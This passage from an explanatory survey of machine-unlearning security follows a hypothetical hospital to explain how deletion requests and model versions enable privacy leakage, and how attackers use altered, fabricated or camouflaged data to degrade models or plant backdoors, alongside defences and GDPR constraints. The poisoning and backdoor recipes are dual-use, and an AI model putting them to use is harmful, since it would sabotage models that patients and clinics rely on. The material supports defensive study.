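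None of the attacks above involves a participant who chooses deletion requests based on the model's earlier answers. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 250 unlearned versions between two queries, but the deletions didn't depend on the model's answers. The attacker in *Dual-View Inference Attack* makes all his requests at once, and the one in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* has no say in what the operator deletes. The reported success rates may therefore understate what such a participant could learn over time.

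Adaptive requests can also break a guarantee that looks exact. Suppose the hospital uses SISA with two shards and randomly split a clinic's 20 scans between them. The clinic infers from the model's outputs which of its scans are in shard A and asks the hospital to delete only those. If ten remain, all ten are in shard B, whereas a fresh random split would put ten scans in the same shard only one time in 512. No part of the new model was trained on a deleted scan, but the model no longer comes from the same distribution as one trained afresh on the remaining data, because the clinic's requests affected how the remaining scans are split. SISA's guarantee relies on people choosing their requests without knowing the random split.

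Differential privacy gives stronger protection. Suppose the hospital trains every version from scratch with fresh noise at the same ε. If a patient's data is in k versions, it can make any combined outcome at most e^(kε) times as likely, even when each request depends on earlier answers. With ε at 0.1, the limit for ten versions is about 2.7 times. The limit grows with each released version that includes her data, so a clinic that can force many updates can weaken her protection.

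### When only the new model is available

The attacker in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* sees only the unlearned model, not the original, and tries to tell a deleted record from one that was never in the data. This would be impossible after full retraining, because neither record contributed to the new model. Approximate methods can leave a trace of the deleted record.

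His method, RULI, treats each record separately. For a record z, he trains some imitation models on data that includes z and then unlearns it. He trains others that never had z and puts them through the same unlearning procedure for other records. He then asks which group the real model resembles:

Λ(z) = p(the model's answer on z, if z was deleted) / p(the model's answer on z, if z was never used)

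A ratio above 1 points to deletion. Testing each record separately matters because scans differ in difficulty. A model may give a textbook case of pneumonia a confidence of 0.98 whether or not it trained on that scan. An unusual scan might get 0.3 from a model that never trained on it and 0.6 from one that only partly unlearned it. An attack that applied a single threshold to every scan would flag the textbook case and miss the unusual one.

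Average accuracy hides this problem. Suppose the hospital deletes 1,000 scans, of which 950 leave no trace and 50 leave a clear one. An attack that mistakes 1 per cent of unseen scans for deleted ones might find 45 of the 50 exposed scans and, by chance, nine or ten of the other 950. On equal numbers of deleted and unseen scans, its overall accuracy would be about 52 per cent. The hospital might call that harmless, although 90 per cent of the exposed patients have lost their privacy. Most tests of unlearning methods report averages like this one, often over randomly chosen records, most of which are safe.

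RULI's attacker therefore chooses records that models tend to memorise. Against an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, the attacker identified at least 20 per cent of the deleted images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while wrongly identifying 1 per cent of unseen images as deleted. For short sequences of text in a language model, the share identified was up to 54 per cent. These figures apply to the people at greatest risk and would badly overstate the danger to an ordinary patient. At the hospital, someone with a rare disease is more likely to be exposed.

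Exposed records were also harder to remove when the operator unlearned them together with ordinary ones. The paper suggests that averaging the gradients of the whole group makes the update too weak for the exposed records, which need it most.

### Defences and their costs

Returning only the name of the likeliest diagnosis would defeat the clerk in the opening example, because the answer is "disease" at both 0.98 and 0.61. In Chen and colleagues' tests on logistic regression, this defence reduced the attack's AUC from 0.976 to 0.546. Returning the top diagnosis with its probability barely helped, leaving the AUC at 0.947, because the attacker could divide the remaining probability evenly among the other classes. Chen and colleagues warn that other researchers have largely recovered probabilities from labels with repeated queries, so the clerk might get around the label-only defence. That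 defence also withholds useful information from the clinics, whose doctors would treat a 51 per cent probability of disease very differently from a 99 per cent one.

They also tried temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a fixed number before converting them to probabilities, making the probabilities more even. The AUC fell to between 0.61 and 0.65. This protection is fragile because anyone who learns the number can recover the gaps between the raw scores by multiplying the gaps between the logarithms of the probabilities by that number.

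*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* compares three defences against its own attack, using a small convolutional network. One defence, dropout, makes it harder for the network to memorise examples by switching off a random share of its neurons during training, here 95 per cent in one layer.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack score | CIFAR-10: model accuracy | CINIC-10: attack score | CINIC-10: model accuracy |
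|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% | 77.2% | 55.6% |
| Labels only | 53.3% | 68.0% | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% | 58.4% | 54.9% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% | 34.9% | 40.1% |

Releasing only labels helped less here than against Chen and colleagues' attack because the undefended model was right about every training image but only about 68 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images. A wrong label was therefore a strong sign that an image had never been in the data. Reducing overfitting would address the cause, and dropout partly does this with a modest loss of accuracy. On CINIC-10, dropout lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, although the attack still scored far above guessing.

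In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, differential privacy reduced every attack to roughly the level of guessing, but it also lowered the models' accuracy by between 33 and 43 points, a loss few hospitals would accept. Stopping training early reduced accuracy much less in one case. An ALLCNN trained on images of house numbers for ten passes instead of 200 lost about 5 points of accuracy, and the attack's success rate fell from 82 to 63 per cent. On CIFAR-10, early stopping lowered accuracy far more and gave less protection.

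Weak differential privacy settings can seem more protective in tests than their formal guarantees justify. Chen and colleagues' attack reached an AUC of only about 0.52 at ε = 4.64, which formally allows an outcome to become about 100 times as likely. But that result is an average, so a few records of the kind RULI targets could still be exposed.

The hospital could also process requests in batches, to make each patient's deletion harder to distinguish from the others. When Chen and colleagues deleted ten of 5,000 records at once, the attack's AUC against logistic regression fell from 0.972 to 0.842. The AUC was unexpectedly higher, at 0.940, when they also added ten new records, so the exact benefit of batching is uncertain. Waiting to fill a batch also keeps the patient's data in the model for longer, and the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay.

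A hospital that batches many deletion requests together may protect the patients who leave at the expense of those who stay. The three-way attack became more accurate as the operator deleted more data, and the dual-view attack relies on a large deletion to change the model's answers on unseen scans. If the hospital uses an approximate unlearning method, mixed batches could also leave the most exposed records only partly removed.

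Chen and colleagues recommend SISA because it averages the answers of several models. With five shards, if one model's answer falls by 0.37, the average falls by only 0.074, and their attack did worse against SISA than against full retraining. In the 2026 results, however, the three-way attack did better against SISA, scoring 95.6 per cent on TinyImageNet compared with 92.5 against full retraining. The difference was similar on CIFAR-100 and almost zero on CINIC-10. One possible explanation is that full retraining adds random changes to every answer, while SISA leaves most of its models untouched, so the smaller change caused by a deletion is easier to see. Given these results, a hospital shouldn't choose SISA as a way to protect privacy against users.

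A different approach is to make the model's outputs depend on less of each scan to begin with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRFU*, start with a model in two parts. One part compresses the input X into a short representation Z, and the other predicts the label Y from Z alone. Training minimises

β I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y)

which rewards the model for discarding details of the scan while keeping whatever helps the diagnosis. β sets how strongly it discards. To delete a patient's data, CRFU reduces the mutual information between the representation and her scan and label, with a constraint that limits the damage to what the model learned from everybody else.

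The defence targets an attacker who feeds the difference between the two versions' outputs into a network trained to rebuild the deleted image. Because the outputs come only from Z, they can't contain more information about the scan than Z does. Wang and colleagues report that CRFU improved protection against reconstruction by about 200 per cent on handwritten digits, measured by the error in the rebuilt images, and reduced accuracy by 1.5 per cent. That is a much better trade-off than differential privacy offered in the other studies, but ten digit shapes are easy to compress, and a lung scan may contain small details that matter to the diagnosis. The hospital also has to build its model this way from the start. And since the model must keep whatever predicts the diagnosis, a change in its confidence could still reveal that somebody left, even if the attacker can't rebuild the scan.

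### Hiding the old version

The hospital can stop answering queries with the old version as soon as the new one is ready. Someone who starts investigating only after the switch can't compare the two versions. They can't build Hu and colleagues' probes, which need the original model, or measure how much a scan's probability has changed.

The clerk is in a better position because he saved the answers to his queries. He didn't have to guess who would leave, since he could have queried every scan in the clinic's files and kept the results. Probes made in advance would work the same way. A clinic that makes its own requests doesn't need the old version to stay online, because it can query each version while it is current.

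Attacks that need only one version of the model still work when the old version is hidden. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with only the new model could tell members of the training set from non-members more than 80 per cent of the time, so hiding the old model does not protect patients whose records remain in the training data. RULI also still works if the hospital used an approximate unlearning method that left traces of the deleted records. Full retraining removes those traces and, if the hospital also hides the old model, protects the departing patient from anyone who had not already saved that model or its outputs.

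Quickly withdrawing the old model makes it harder for a patient to check the deletion with a test like *TAPE*, which compares answers from the old and new models. But she knows when she is about to make a deletion request, so she can save the old model's answers first.

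## Participants who sabotage the model through deletion requests

When a clinic asks the hospital to delete a scan, the model changes for every clinic that uses it. An attacker can use deletion requests to lower the model's overall accuracy, cause a particular mistake or raise the hospital's computing costs.

In a direct attack, the attacker only sends a deletion request to a model that is already in use. In a prepared attack, he plants data in the training set and sends the request later. The hospital has a better chance of stopping direct attacks than prepared ones, because many direct attacks rely on uploading something false. In a prepared attack, the requests are for data that the hospital did train on, and they come from the person who contributed it.

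### Altered examples and over-unlearning

A cloud company that unlearns whatever users upload is easy to attack directly. In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu and colleagues define over-unlearning by comparing an honest request with a dishonest one. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of dogs and would still recognise 88 per cent after unlearning some of a user's dog photographs. If the user instead uploads altered versions of those photographs and its accuracy on dogs falls to 80 per cent, the model has over-unlearned.

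A simple way to sabotage the model is to blend another image into each one submitted for deletion. For example, a user with the right to delete photographs of airplanes can blend a cat into each one, so that the server also removes some of what the model has learned about cats. With 2,000 half-and-half blends on CIFAR-10, accuracy on cats was 8.1 percentage points lower than after an honest request. Blending had no measurable effect on CIFAR-100 or STL-10, and almost none on CIFAR-10 when the user blended in birds, horses or ships at a lower strength.

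The stronger attack changes each photograph slightly so that it lies close to a decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. The user needs only the model's probabilities to tell whether each change brings the photograph closer to the boundary.

A simple model shows why borderline examples do more damage. Suppose it turns a weighted sum of a scan's measurements x into a probability p of disease. For a scan that does show disease, the gradient of the loss is

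∇L = −(1 − p) x

If the model gives the scan a probability of 0.98, the gradient is 0.02 times x. If the attacker alters the scan until the probability falls to 0.51, the gradient is 0.49 times x. One step of gradient ascent then moves the weights about 25 times as far, even though the altered scan may look almost the same.

Hu and colleagues mainly tested an unlearning method that raises the loss on the submitted images and lowers it on images of random noise. An honest request to delete 400 airplanes from CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on airplanes from 87.8 to 81.7 per cent, while a request with altered versions of the same photographs lowered it to about 29.5 per cent. With 2,000 altered photographs, half of the airplanes in the training set, the model recognised about 2 per cent of airplanes. Its accuracy across all ten classes fell to 66.4 per cent, compared with 78.7 per cent after an honest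 request.

The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. The model had previously classified 878 test airplanes correctly. When he moved all 2,000 airplanes towards the boundary with cats, it classified 378 of those 878 as cats, compared with five after an honest request.

Airplanes on this network were a favourable case for the attacker. Deleting 400 altered images of birds, horses or ships lowered overall accuracy by 2 to 5 points more than an honest request did, and deleting altered airplane images from a ResNet lowered it by at most 2.5 points more. The attacker also needs a lot of data. The 400 photographs were 1 per cent of the training set, equivalent to 1,000 of the hospital's scans, so a clinic with 200 scans would probably do less harm.

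### Requests for data the model never saw

Most unlearning methods assume that the data in a deletion request was in the training set. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker submits data that wasn't and nobody checks. The attacker starts with 10 to 100 images and alters them so that unlearning them will damage the model as much as possible. With white-box access, the attacker can run the unlearning on a copy of the model, measure the error on the remaining data, and calculate which pixel changes would increase it.

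| Dataset | Test accuracy after an honest request | After a white-box attack | After a black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87–88% | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | About 89%, inferred from the reported drop | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The attack figures are the best results from a search over many settings and several starting sets of images. The white-box attack on CIFAR-10 was still reliable, lowering accuracy by an average of at least 80 points for every request size. On ImageNet, a request with 100 images lowered accuracy by an average of 88 points, but one with ten images lowered it by only 35.

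The black-box figure for CIFAR-10 is doubtful. The abstract of *Unlearn and Burn* gives a test accuracy of 8.5 per cent, but the largest black-box fall in the 2024 preprint's detailed results is 38 points, which would leave accuracy near 50 per cent. The attack also assumes more access than "black-box" suggests. The attacker can't see the weights, but learns the model's error on the remaining data after each trial unlearning, and may need thousands of trials. A clinic that could only query the live model would have to send a real deletion request for each trial, and the hospital would surely notice.

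A more realistic attacker would train his own model, design the request against it, and submit that request to the real server. When Huang, Liu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a ten-image request lowered accuracy on the remaining data by 48 points on average, but a 100-image request lowered it by less than 4. They trained the attacker's model on the same public dataset as the target, which an outsider couldn't do with the hospital's scans.

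All three unlearning methods in the study use gradient ascent. One uses nothing else, one also trains on the remaining data, and one also keeps the model's answers on the remaining data close to the original model's. The additions barely helped, and accuracy on the remaining data still fell by about 90 points or more in the worst cases. This is probably because requests this small trigger only a single update. When that update is computed, the model still fits the remaining data well and its answers still match the original model's, so the additions have almost nothing to correct.

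Huang, Liu and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain how small alterations can add up. The model's weights are the sum of its training examples,

w = Σ y_i x_i

where y is +1 for disease and −1 for healthy, and the sign of w·x gives the diagnosis. To delete an example, the server subtracts yx. Suppose w has length 100, and the attacker alters each example so that the server subtracts an extra 0.5 in the direction of w. After 200 such deletions, the extra subtractions add up to the whole of w, and any more reverse the model's answers for nearly everyone. Nothing limits how much the server subtracts, because it never asks whether the altered examples contributed to w.

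Exact unlearning isn't vulnerable to fabricated data in deletion requests. A server that retrains uses the request only to decide which records to leave out, so altered pixels never reach the model. If a participant asks to delete data that the server never had, the server has no records to leave out.

### Checking whether the data is real

A server that uses an approximate unlearning method can compare each image submitted for deletion with its training data. To save space, it might store a short code calculated from each training image and reject any request whose code is too far from all the stored ones. It can't demand an exact match, because honest users often no longer have the original file. Hu and colleagues note that compressing an image or converting it to another format can make a valid request fail the check, which could expose the server to a fine under the GDPR. They add that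 sharing the stored codes with a host could reveal who is in the training set.

Huang, Liu and colleagues tested whether six distance measures, including LPIPS and the plain difference between pixels, could distinguish altered images from honest copies that had gone through JPEG compression. The measures worked well when the attacker could alter the images freely, with AUCs between 0.80 and 1.00. When the alterations were limited in size, the attack still lowered accuracy on the remaining data by 84 points, but no AUC was above 0.43. For LPIPS and pixel differences, the AUC was 0.00. Every altered image was closer to its original than any compressed copy was, so a threshold strict enough to stop the attack would also have rejected every honest user.

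Hu and colleagues consider using membership inference to check requests, but it needs a lot of computation and works poorly on models that generalise well. Huang, Liu and colleagues propose a better solution, in which the server uses the uploaded image only to find the closest match in its training data, then unlearns the stored original. Honest users can send compressed copies, and the server never unlearns an attacker's altered image. The hospital can do this easily because it has the scans. It doesn't need an upload, since a patient can identify herself and the hospital can find her record. The cloud company would have to ask the hospital to look up each scan.

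### Choosing which genuine data to delete

Even if the server looks up the original records, an attacker can still choose which of his real records to delete. Huang, Liu and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. Error on the remaining data averaged 3.8 per cent across the sets but reached 30.9 per cent for the worst one. An attacker who searched deliberately could probably find worse sets. With sets of 100 images, the highest error was only 1.1 per cent, perhaps because the average gradient of a large group depends less on a few unusual images.

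Retraining gives an attacker much less opportunity to sabotage the model. Over 500 random choices of 100 images to delete, the average test error after retraining was 19.3 per cent and the worst was 20.7 per cent. Because training is random, some of the difference between the average and the worst would appear even if the attacker deleted nothing.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, show that deleting genuine data can also create a backdoor. Their attacker never contributes anything harmful. He searches for a set of his own records to delete and a faint pattern to use as a trigger, and tries to make this total as small as possible:

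α · (error on ordinary images) + β · (failure of the trigger) + γ · (number of deletions)

The first and last terms keep the attack inconspicuous, and α, β and γ set the balance. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which had an accuracy of 91.0 per cent before the attack, one step of gradient ascent gave these results:

| Share of training data from the attacker | Share of training data deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Trigger success |
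|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 87.1% | 72.3% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

The attack still worked when honest users also requested deletions. In a test where the attacker had contributed 40 per cent of the data and other users made 60 per cent of the deletions, the trigger worked about 75 per cent of the time. When the attacker couldn't see the weights and had to plan the attack on an imitation model, the success rate ranged from 22 to 65 per cent, depending on the architectures of the two models.

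The comparison in this study doesn't show how much the deletions contributed to the attack's success. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare their attack with one that used random deletions and a random trigger, which succeeded about 2 per cent of the time. But a carefully chosen pattern can often cause errors in a neural network that nobody has tampered with, so a fairer comparison would have used the same optimised trigger with random deletions. The attacker also holds an implausibly large share of the training data for many services. At the hospital, 10 per cent of the data is 10,000 scans.

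### Poison that a deletion uncovers

Camouflaged poisoning needs far less data than that. The attacker prepares two sets: the poison, D_p, and masking data, D_m, which hides the poison's effect. Everyone else's data is D_c. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker creates D_p and D_m and contributes both.
2. The hospital trains on D_c, D_p and D_m together. The model behaves normally, passes its tests and goes into use.
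3. The attacker asks the hospital to delete D_m.
4. The hospital complies, and the attacker exploits the poisoned model.

Suppose the attacker contributes 50 scans of diseased lungs with a small mark in the corner and the label "healthy", plus 150 similar marked scans correctly labelled "diseased". If the model learned the proportions, it would give a marked scan of diseased lungs a 75 per cent probability of disease. Once the attacker has the 150 scans deleted, every marked scan left has the label "healthy", and the model learns to classify marked scans as healthy.

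Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this attack. After the request, D_u is D_m and the remaining data D_r is D_c and D_p together. The hospital has promised to deliver M(D_r), the model it would have trained without D_m, which is the poisoned model. The attacker could have produced the same model by contributing only D_p at the start, but then the hospital's checks might have exposed the poisoning before the model went into use.

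Di, Douglas and colleagues introduced the attack in *Hidden Poison* (2022). Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one specific image, and every planted image looks correctly labelled. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette and Imagewoof, two small subsets of ImageNet. The method adjusts the planted images by matching gradients, and it requires white-box access according to a later study, *UBA-Inf*.

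### Backdoors that wait for a deletion

Later attacks use the same steps to install a backdoor, which can affect more than one image. In *UBA-Inf* (2024), Huang, Mao and Zhong assume an attacker who can only query the model, contribute data and request deletions. The masking images contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The attacker slightly adjusts their pixels, using an imitation model and a formula that estimates how each change would affect the finished model. This lets him hide the backdoor with fewer masking images than poisoned ones. In the study's tests, the planted images made up less than 5 per cent of the training data.

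The table shows how often the attacker's trigger, a small patch, worked on a CIFAR-10 model. PUMA is an influence-based correction, and GBU uses gradients to overwrite the deleted images with altered ones.

| Unlearning method | Trigger success before deletion | Trigger success after deletion | Accuracy on ordinary images after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 21.9% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
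| SISA, five shards | 17.0% | 99.9% | 88.7% |
| PUMA | 21.9% | 80.4% | 89.5% |
| GBU | 21.9% | 83.6% | 90.5% |

The two exact methods made the backdoor work almost every time, while the approximate methods left some of the masking in place. After full retraining, the model was as accurate on ordinary images as before, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would see nothing wrong.

An earlier attack, BAMU, also hides a backdoor behind what Liu, Xiong and colleagues call mitigation samples. Huang, Mao and Zhong found that BAMU's trigger already worked 36.7 per cent of the time before deletion, and only about half the time after deletion with PUMA or GBU. They had to adapt BAMU to those two methods because its designers intended it for retraining.

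The attacker in *UBA-Inf* also chooses when to request the deletion, which matters when a server keeps training its model on new data. An ordinary backdoor fades as the model learns from clean examples, and its success rate fell below 50 per cent after about 20 passes through the new data. When the attacker waited until the *UBA-Inf* backdoor had faded to that point before requesting the deletion, it became strong again, and its success rate stayed above 50 per cent for about 80 more passes.

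These results still assume a well-informed attacker. Huang, Mao and Zhong gave him a tenth of the original training set to prepare the attack, reasoning that he could find similar public data. This assumption is realistic for photographs of animals but less so for a hospital's scans, although a clinic would have some scans of its own.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried a prepared attack, but without masking data. Their attacker plants a weak backdoor and later deletes ordinary images to strengthen it. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked 37 per cent of the time before the deletions. Afterwards it worked 58 per cent of the time if the attacker had contributed a tenth of the data and 86 per cent if he had contributed half. Accuracy fell from about 91 per cent to 86 per cent in the first case and 79 per cent in the second, so this version would be much easier to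 notice than *UBA-Inf*.

Later attacks have fewer requirements. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares the poison and the masking data without any access to the provider's model. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the poisoned images come from the class that the attacker wants the model to predict, the masking images come from other classes, and both sets keep their correct labels. Two of the triggers in *UBA-Inf* had already worked with correctly labelled poison. If a hospital's own doctors label the scans, they would correct a diseased scan labelled "healthy", but they would have no reason to change the label of a poisoned scan that was already labelled correctly.

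### Higher costs and harmless data

Some attackers may care less about the model's answers than about how much computation it takes to keep the model up to date. In a slow-down attack, introduced in *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022), the attacker plants data that takes unusually heavy computation to unlearn. The attack targets certified removal, which falls back on full retraining when the accumulated error reaches a limit.

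Suppose the limit is 1 and an ordinary deletion uses 0.001 of it. The hospital can process 1,000 deletions between retrainings. If the attacker alters his scans before training so that each deletion uses 0.5, every second request forces a full retraining. A clinic with 200 such scans could cause 100 retrainings by requesting deletions one at a time. At 20,000 euros each, the retrainings would cost the hospital 2 million euros.

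The hospital could weaken this attack by processing the clinic's requests together, which would require retraining only once. Hu and colleagues also consider the attack demanding, because the attacker must know the training procedure and have access to both the training data and the model's weights. The attack would not make deletion any slower for a server that already retrains for every request, since that server has no faster method for the attacker to disable.

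An attacker can even use data that helps the model. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), the attacker contributes examples that are especially informative for training and later has them deleted. If the model has come to rely on them, losing them should hurt it more than losing the same number of ordinary examples. Tools that search for poisoned data have little to find, and every passive detector that the study tested on CIFAR-10 missed the samples. One of those detectors examines the network's internal representation of each image, where common backdoors usually stand out.

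The harm is also harder to call an attack, because a participant can cause it without doing anything wrong. For example, a rare-disease clinic might withdraw scans that account for most of the model's accuracy on that disease.

### Matching defences to attacks

A server that unlearns only its own stored originals stops attacks that depend on altered or invented data, but no others:

| Attack | Planted before training? | Main harm | Stopped by unlearning the stored originals? |
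|---|---|---|---|
| Altered examples near a boundary | No | Lower accuracy, sometimes a chosen error | Yes |
| Fabricated data | No | Lower accuracy | Yes |
| A harmful choice of genuine data | No | Lower accuracy or a backdoor | No |
| Camouflaged poisoning | Yes | A chosen error or a backdoor | No |
| Slow-down | Yes | More computation | No |
| Informative harmless data | Yes | Lower accuracy | No |

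To defend against prepared attacks, the server has to look for something odd about real data. It could do this before training, but masking makes the poison hard to find. In *UBA-Inf*, Huang, Mao and Zhong tried three filters that look for suspicious training images. Two caught only about 10 per cent of the poisoned images, and the third caught about 30 per cent at best. Such filters could also remove the marks that honest contributors plant to check whether a server deletes their data, because those marks are backdoors too.

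The server can also examine the deletion requests. One check measures how uncertain the model is about each submitted image, using the Gini impurity of its probabilities,

G = 1 − Σ p_c²

where p_c is the probability of class c. G is about 0.02 for a model that is 99 per cent sure of one of two diagnoses and 0.5 for one that can't choose between them. The server rejects requests whose values look unusual. Huang, Mao and Zhong set the threshold so that 90 per cent of honest requests would pass. After full retraining, the backdoor still worked 73 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and between 81 and 90 per cent on three other datasets.

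Another check, for servers that use SISA, measures how much the separate models disagree about an image. With three shards, it reduced the trigger's success rate from 100 to 1.7 per cent on a model that recognises traffic signs. With five shards, the trigger still worked 55 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, it worked more than 90 per cent of the time with either number of shards. A server therefore can't rely on this check without testing it on its own data.

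Testing the model after each deletion is simpler and catches attacks that lower accuracy. The hospital can unlearn on a copy, test the copy on scans of every diagnosis, and put it into use only if it passes, so no clinic would use a model whose accuracy had fallen to 3.6 per cent. Each diagnosis needs its own test because an attack on one class may barely change overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues' attack lowered overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, but when they steered it towards sweet peppers, the model recognised only 2 of the 71 test apples it had previously got right.

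These tests can't find a backdoor unless someone uses the trigger, so the hospital would also need tools that search the model for hidden triggers. It should run them after every deletion, because the tools that Huang, Mao and Zhong tried missed the masked backdoor before deletion but could find it afterwards when the trigger was a simple patch. Fine-tuning the model on clean data then reduced the patch's success rate from 100 to about 10 per cent. But the tools missed a more sophisticated trigger, Narcissus, even after deletion. It still worked at least 83 per cent of the time after full retraining and any of three repair methods.

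If the hospital discovers the damage later, it can restore the previous version of the model. This reverses an attack that used altered data, but the old version still contains the data of every honest patient whose deletion was in the same batch, so the hospital has to process those requests again. Keeping old versions also gives anyone with access to the hospital's files the two sets of weights needed to recover deleted data. Testing a copy before using it avoids most of these problems, because the hospital can delete the old version as soon as the new one passes.

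Rollback is a poor remedy for camouflaged poisoning because restoring the old version, which includes the masking data, hides the backdoor again without removing the poison. The hospital has to find and delete the poisoned data, D_p, and missing some of it can leave the backdoor in place. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) considers a server that has identified only part of the poison. Full retraining without the identified part removed just 40.7 per cent of the poison's effect, because the new model learned the same trigger from the rest. *Potion*'s method, which adjusts the existing weights, removed 93.7 per cent.

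A simpler precaution is possible if the hospital knows who contributed each scan. When a clinic's request to delete some of its scans looks suspicious, the hospital could remove all of that clinic's scans. Camouflaged poisoning works only if the poison D_p remains after the masking data D_m is deleted, so this would defeat an attacker with a single account, though not one who contributed D_p and D_m under different names. It would also make things worse if the clinic had planted informative harmless data, since the hospital would lose even more of the data the model relied on.

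### The duty to honour valid requests

Every screening method has to comply with Article 17 of the GDPR, which has no exception for requests that a statistical test flags as unusual. A check that accepts 90 per cent of honest requests would wrongly reject about 100 out of every 1,000. A test based on the model's uncertainty is also likely to flag unusual scans, so it could repeatedly reject requests from patients with rare diseases, whose scans are often the easiest to detect in a model.

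The hospital can reduce the conflict by treating a warning as a reason to investigate. The GDPR normally gives it one month to act on a request, which leaves time to unlearn the data on a copy of the model, test the result and look at the contributor's other data. If the deletion lowers accuracy, the hospital still has to remove the patient's data, but it can choose to retrain, which avoids the large, uncontrolled changes that gradient ascent can cause. Retraining doesn't help if the request uncovers hidden poison. In that case, the hospital should remove the poison along with the data in the request.

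The legal duty to delete data is also strongest for the participants who can do the least damage. The right to erasure belongs to the person whom the data describes, and a patient with one scan can do little. A clinic that wants 200 scans removed could do more, but unless it is acting for the patients, it can't invoke their right and has to rely on its agreement with the hospital. That agreement could let the hospital delay, batch and inspect requests. Invented images aren't covered by the right, because they aren't anyone's personal data. These limits would protect a photo service less, because one person may have uploaded thousands of pictures of himself and can lawfully ask for any of them to be deleted.

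## Participants who hold the weights: federated clients and downloaders

Some participants have authorized access to a model's weights. In federated learning, the server sends the weights to its clients, and anyone can download the weights of an openly released language model.

### What a client sees when another leaves

When 20 hospitals train a model together, each can save every version of the shared weights it receives. If hospital C withdraws, the other 19 already have weights that include its contribution and will soon receive weights that shouldn't include it. They then hold both versions, like the cloud company that attempts unlearning inversion.

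A participant can sometimes easily work out a departing client's updates by comparing the model before and after unlearning. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a federated unlearning method that subtracts the departing client's accumulated updates from the model and then repairs the damage. Suppose all 20 hospitals are the same size and took part in every round, and the departing hospital C's updates to one weight add up to 0.8. The server counted each update at one twentieth, so subtracting them lowers the weight by 0.04. A hospital that sees the model just before and just after the subtraction can multiply the difference by 20 to recover the 0.8. If the server repairs the model before sending it out, the difference also includes the effects of the repair, so hospital C's part is harder to isolate.

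### Retaliating against a client that leaves

A hospital that stays may resent another's departure, because unlearning interrupts training, takes time and computation, and can make the shared model worse. *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* (Sheng, Bao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies a client that tries to punish the one that left.

Sheng and colleagues' attacker has its own data, the model's architecture and the shared weights from before and after the unlearning. It doesn't know which unlearning method the server used and can't see other clients' updates. It has to know when the unlearning happened, but servers often announce this to all clients. Sheng and colleagues add that a client can detect an unannounced removal from changes in the pattern of updates.

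The attack has three stages. In the first, the attacker trains a classifier to tell whether a record was deleted, is still in the data or was never in it. The attacker has no data from the other hospitals, so it generates artificial records that the old model classifies with high confidence. It then trains the classifier much as Chen, Zhang and colleagues did, but on a simulated federated system in which some clients leave and others stay.

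The attacker then uses the classifier to search for records like hospital C's. It generates random records and keeps those to which the old model assigns a high probability and which the classifier labels as deleted. Many of these will be false alarms, so the attacker tests each one. Suppose a record gets a probability of 0.97 from the old model and 0.70 from the new one. The attacker gives the classifier 0.97 for both models, as if the record had not been deleted, and the classifier should label it "still in the data". It then gives 0.70 for both, and the label should be "never in the data". If either label is wrong, the attacker discards the record. It adjusts the remaining records to make the classifier more certain, with a penalty for records that are too similar to one another.

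Up to this point, the attacker has behaved normally in every training round. In the last stage, it uses the reconstructed records in one of two ways:

- In an anti-unlearning attack, it trains on them so that the shared model relearns what hospital C wanted removed.
- In a discrimination-unlearning attack, it uses them to poison the model, so that the model performs badly on hospital C's data and on similar patients.

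Sheng and colleagues report that both attacks worked across various unlearning methods and settings, and that the final stage needs only a few rounds. The anti-unlearning attack is especially awkward for an honest server, because if hospital C later tests the model and finds traces of its data, it may conclude that the server never removed them.

The attack is mainly suited to tables of data, not images. A record of 20 yes-or-no answers has about a million possible values, so a random search can find plausible ones, but a scan has far too many for that. The retaliation may also work with reconstructed records that match no real patients, as long as they resemble hospital C's patients as a group. Successful retaliation therefore doesn't show that the attacker recovered any individual's record.

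### Deletion requests aimed at one person

In *FedMUA*, the attacker is the client that asks for deletion, and the victim is one person whose data belongs to another client. In the paper's example, competing banks train a credit-rating model together, and one bank wants the model to give a rival's customer a low rating without changing anyone else's rating.

The attacker starts by finding the examples in its own data that most support the customer's good rating. The influence-based correction described earlier estimates that deleting an example x_j moves the weights by H⁻¹∇L(x_j). The loss on the target customer, x_t, therefore rises by about

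∇L(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x_j)

The larger this number, the more the deletion hurts the customer. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that simply deleting the most influential examples didn't work, partly because the server combines the attacker's update with everyone else's. Changing the examples' labels would be easy for the server to detect, so the attacker instead alters their features slightly, within a fixed limit, to make them more like the target, and asks the server to unlearn the altered features.

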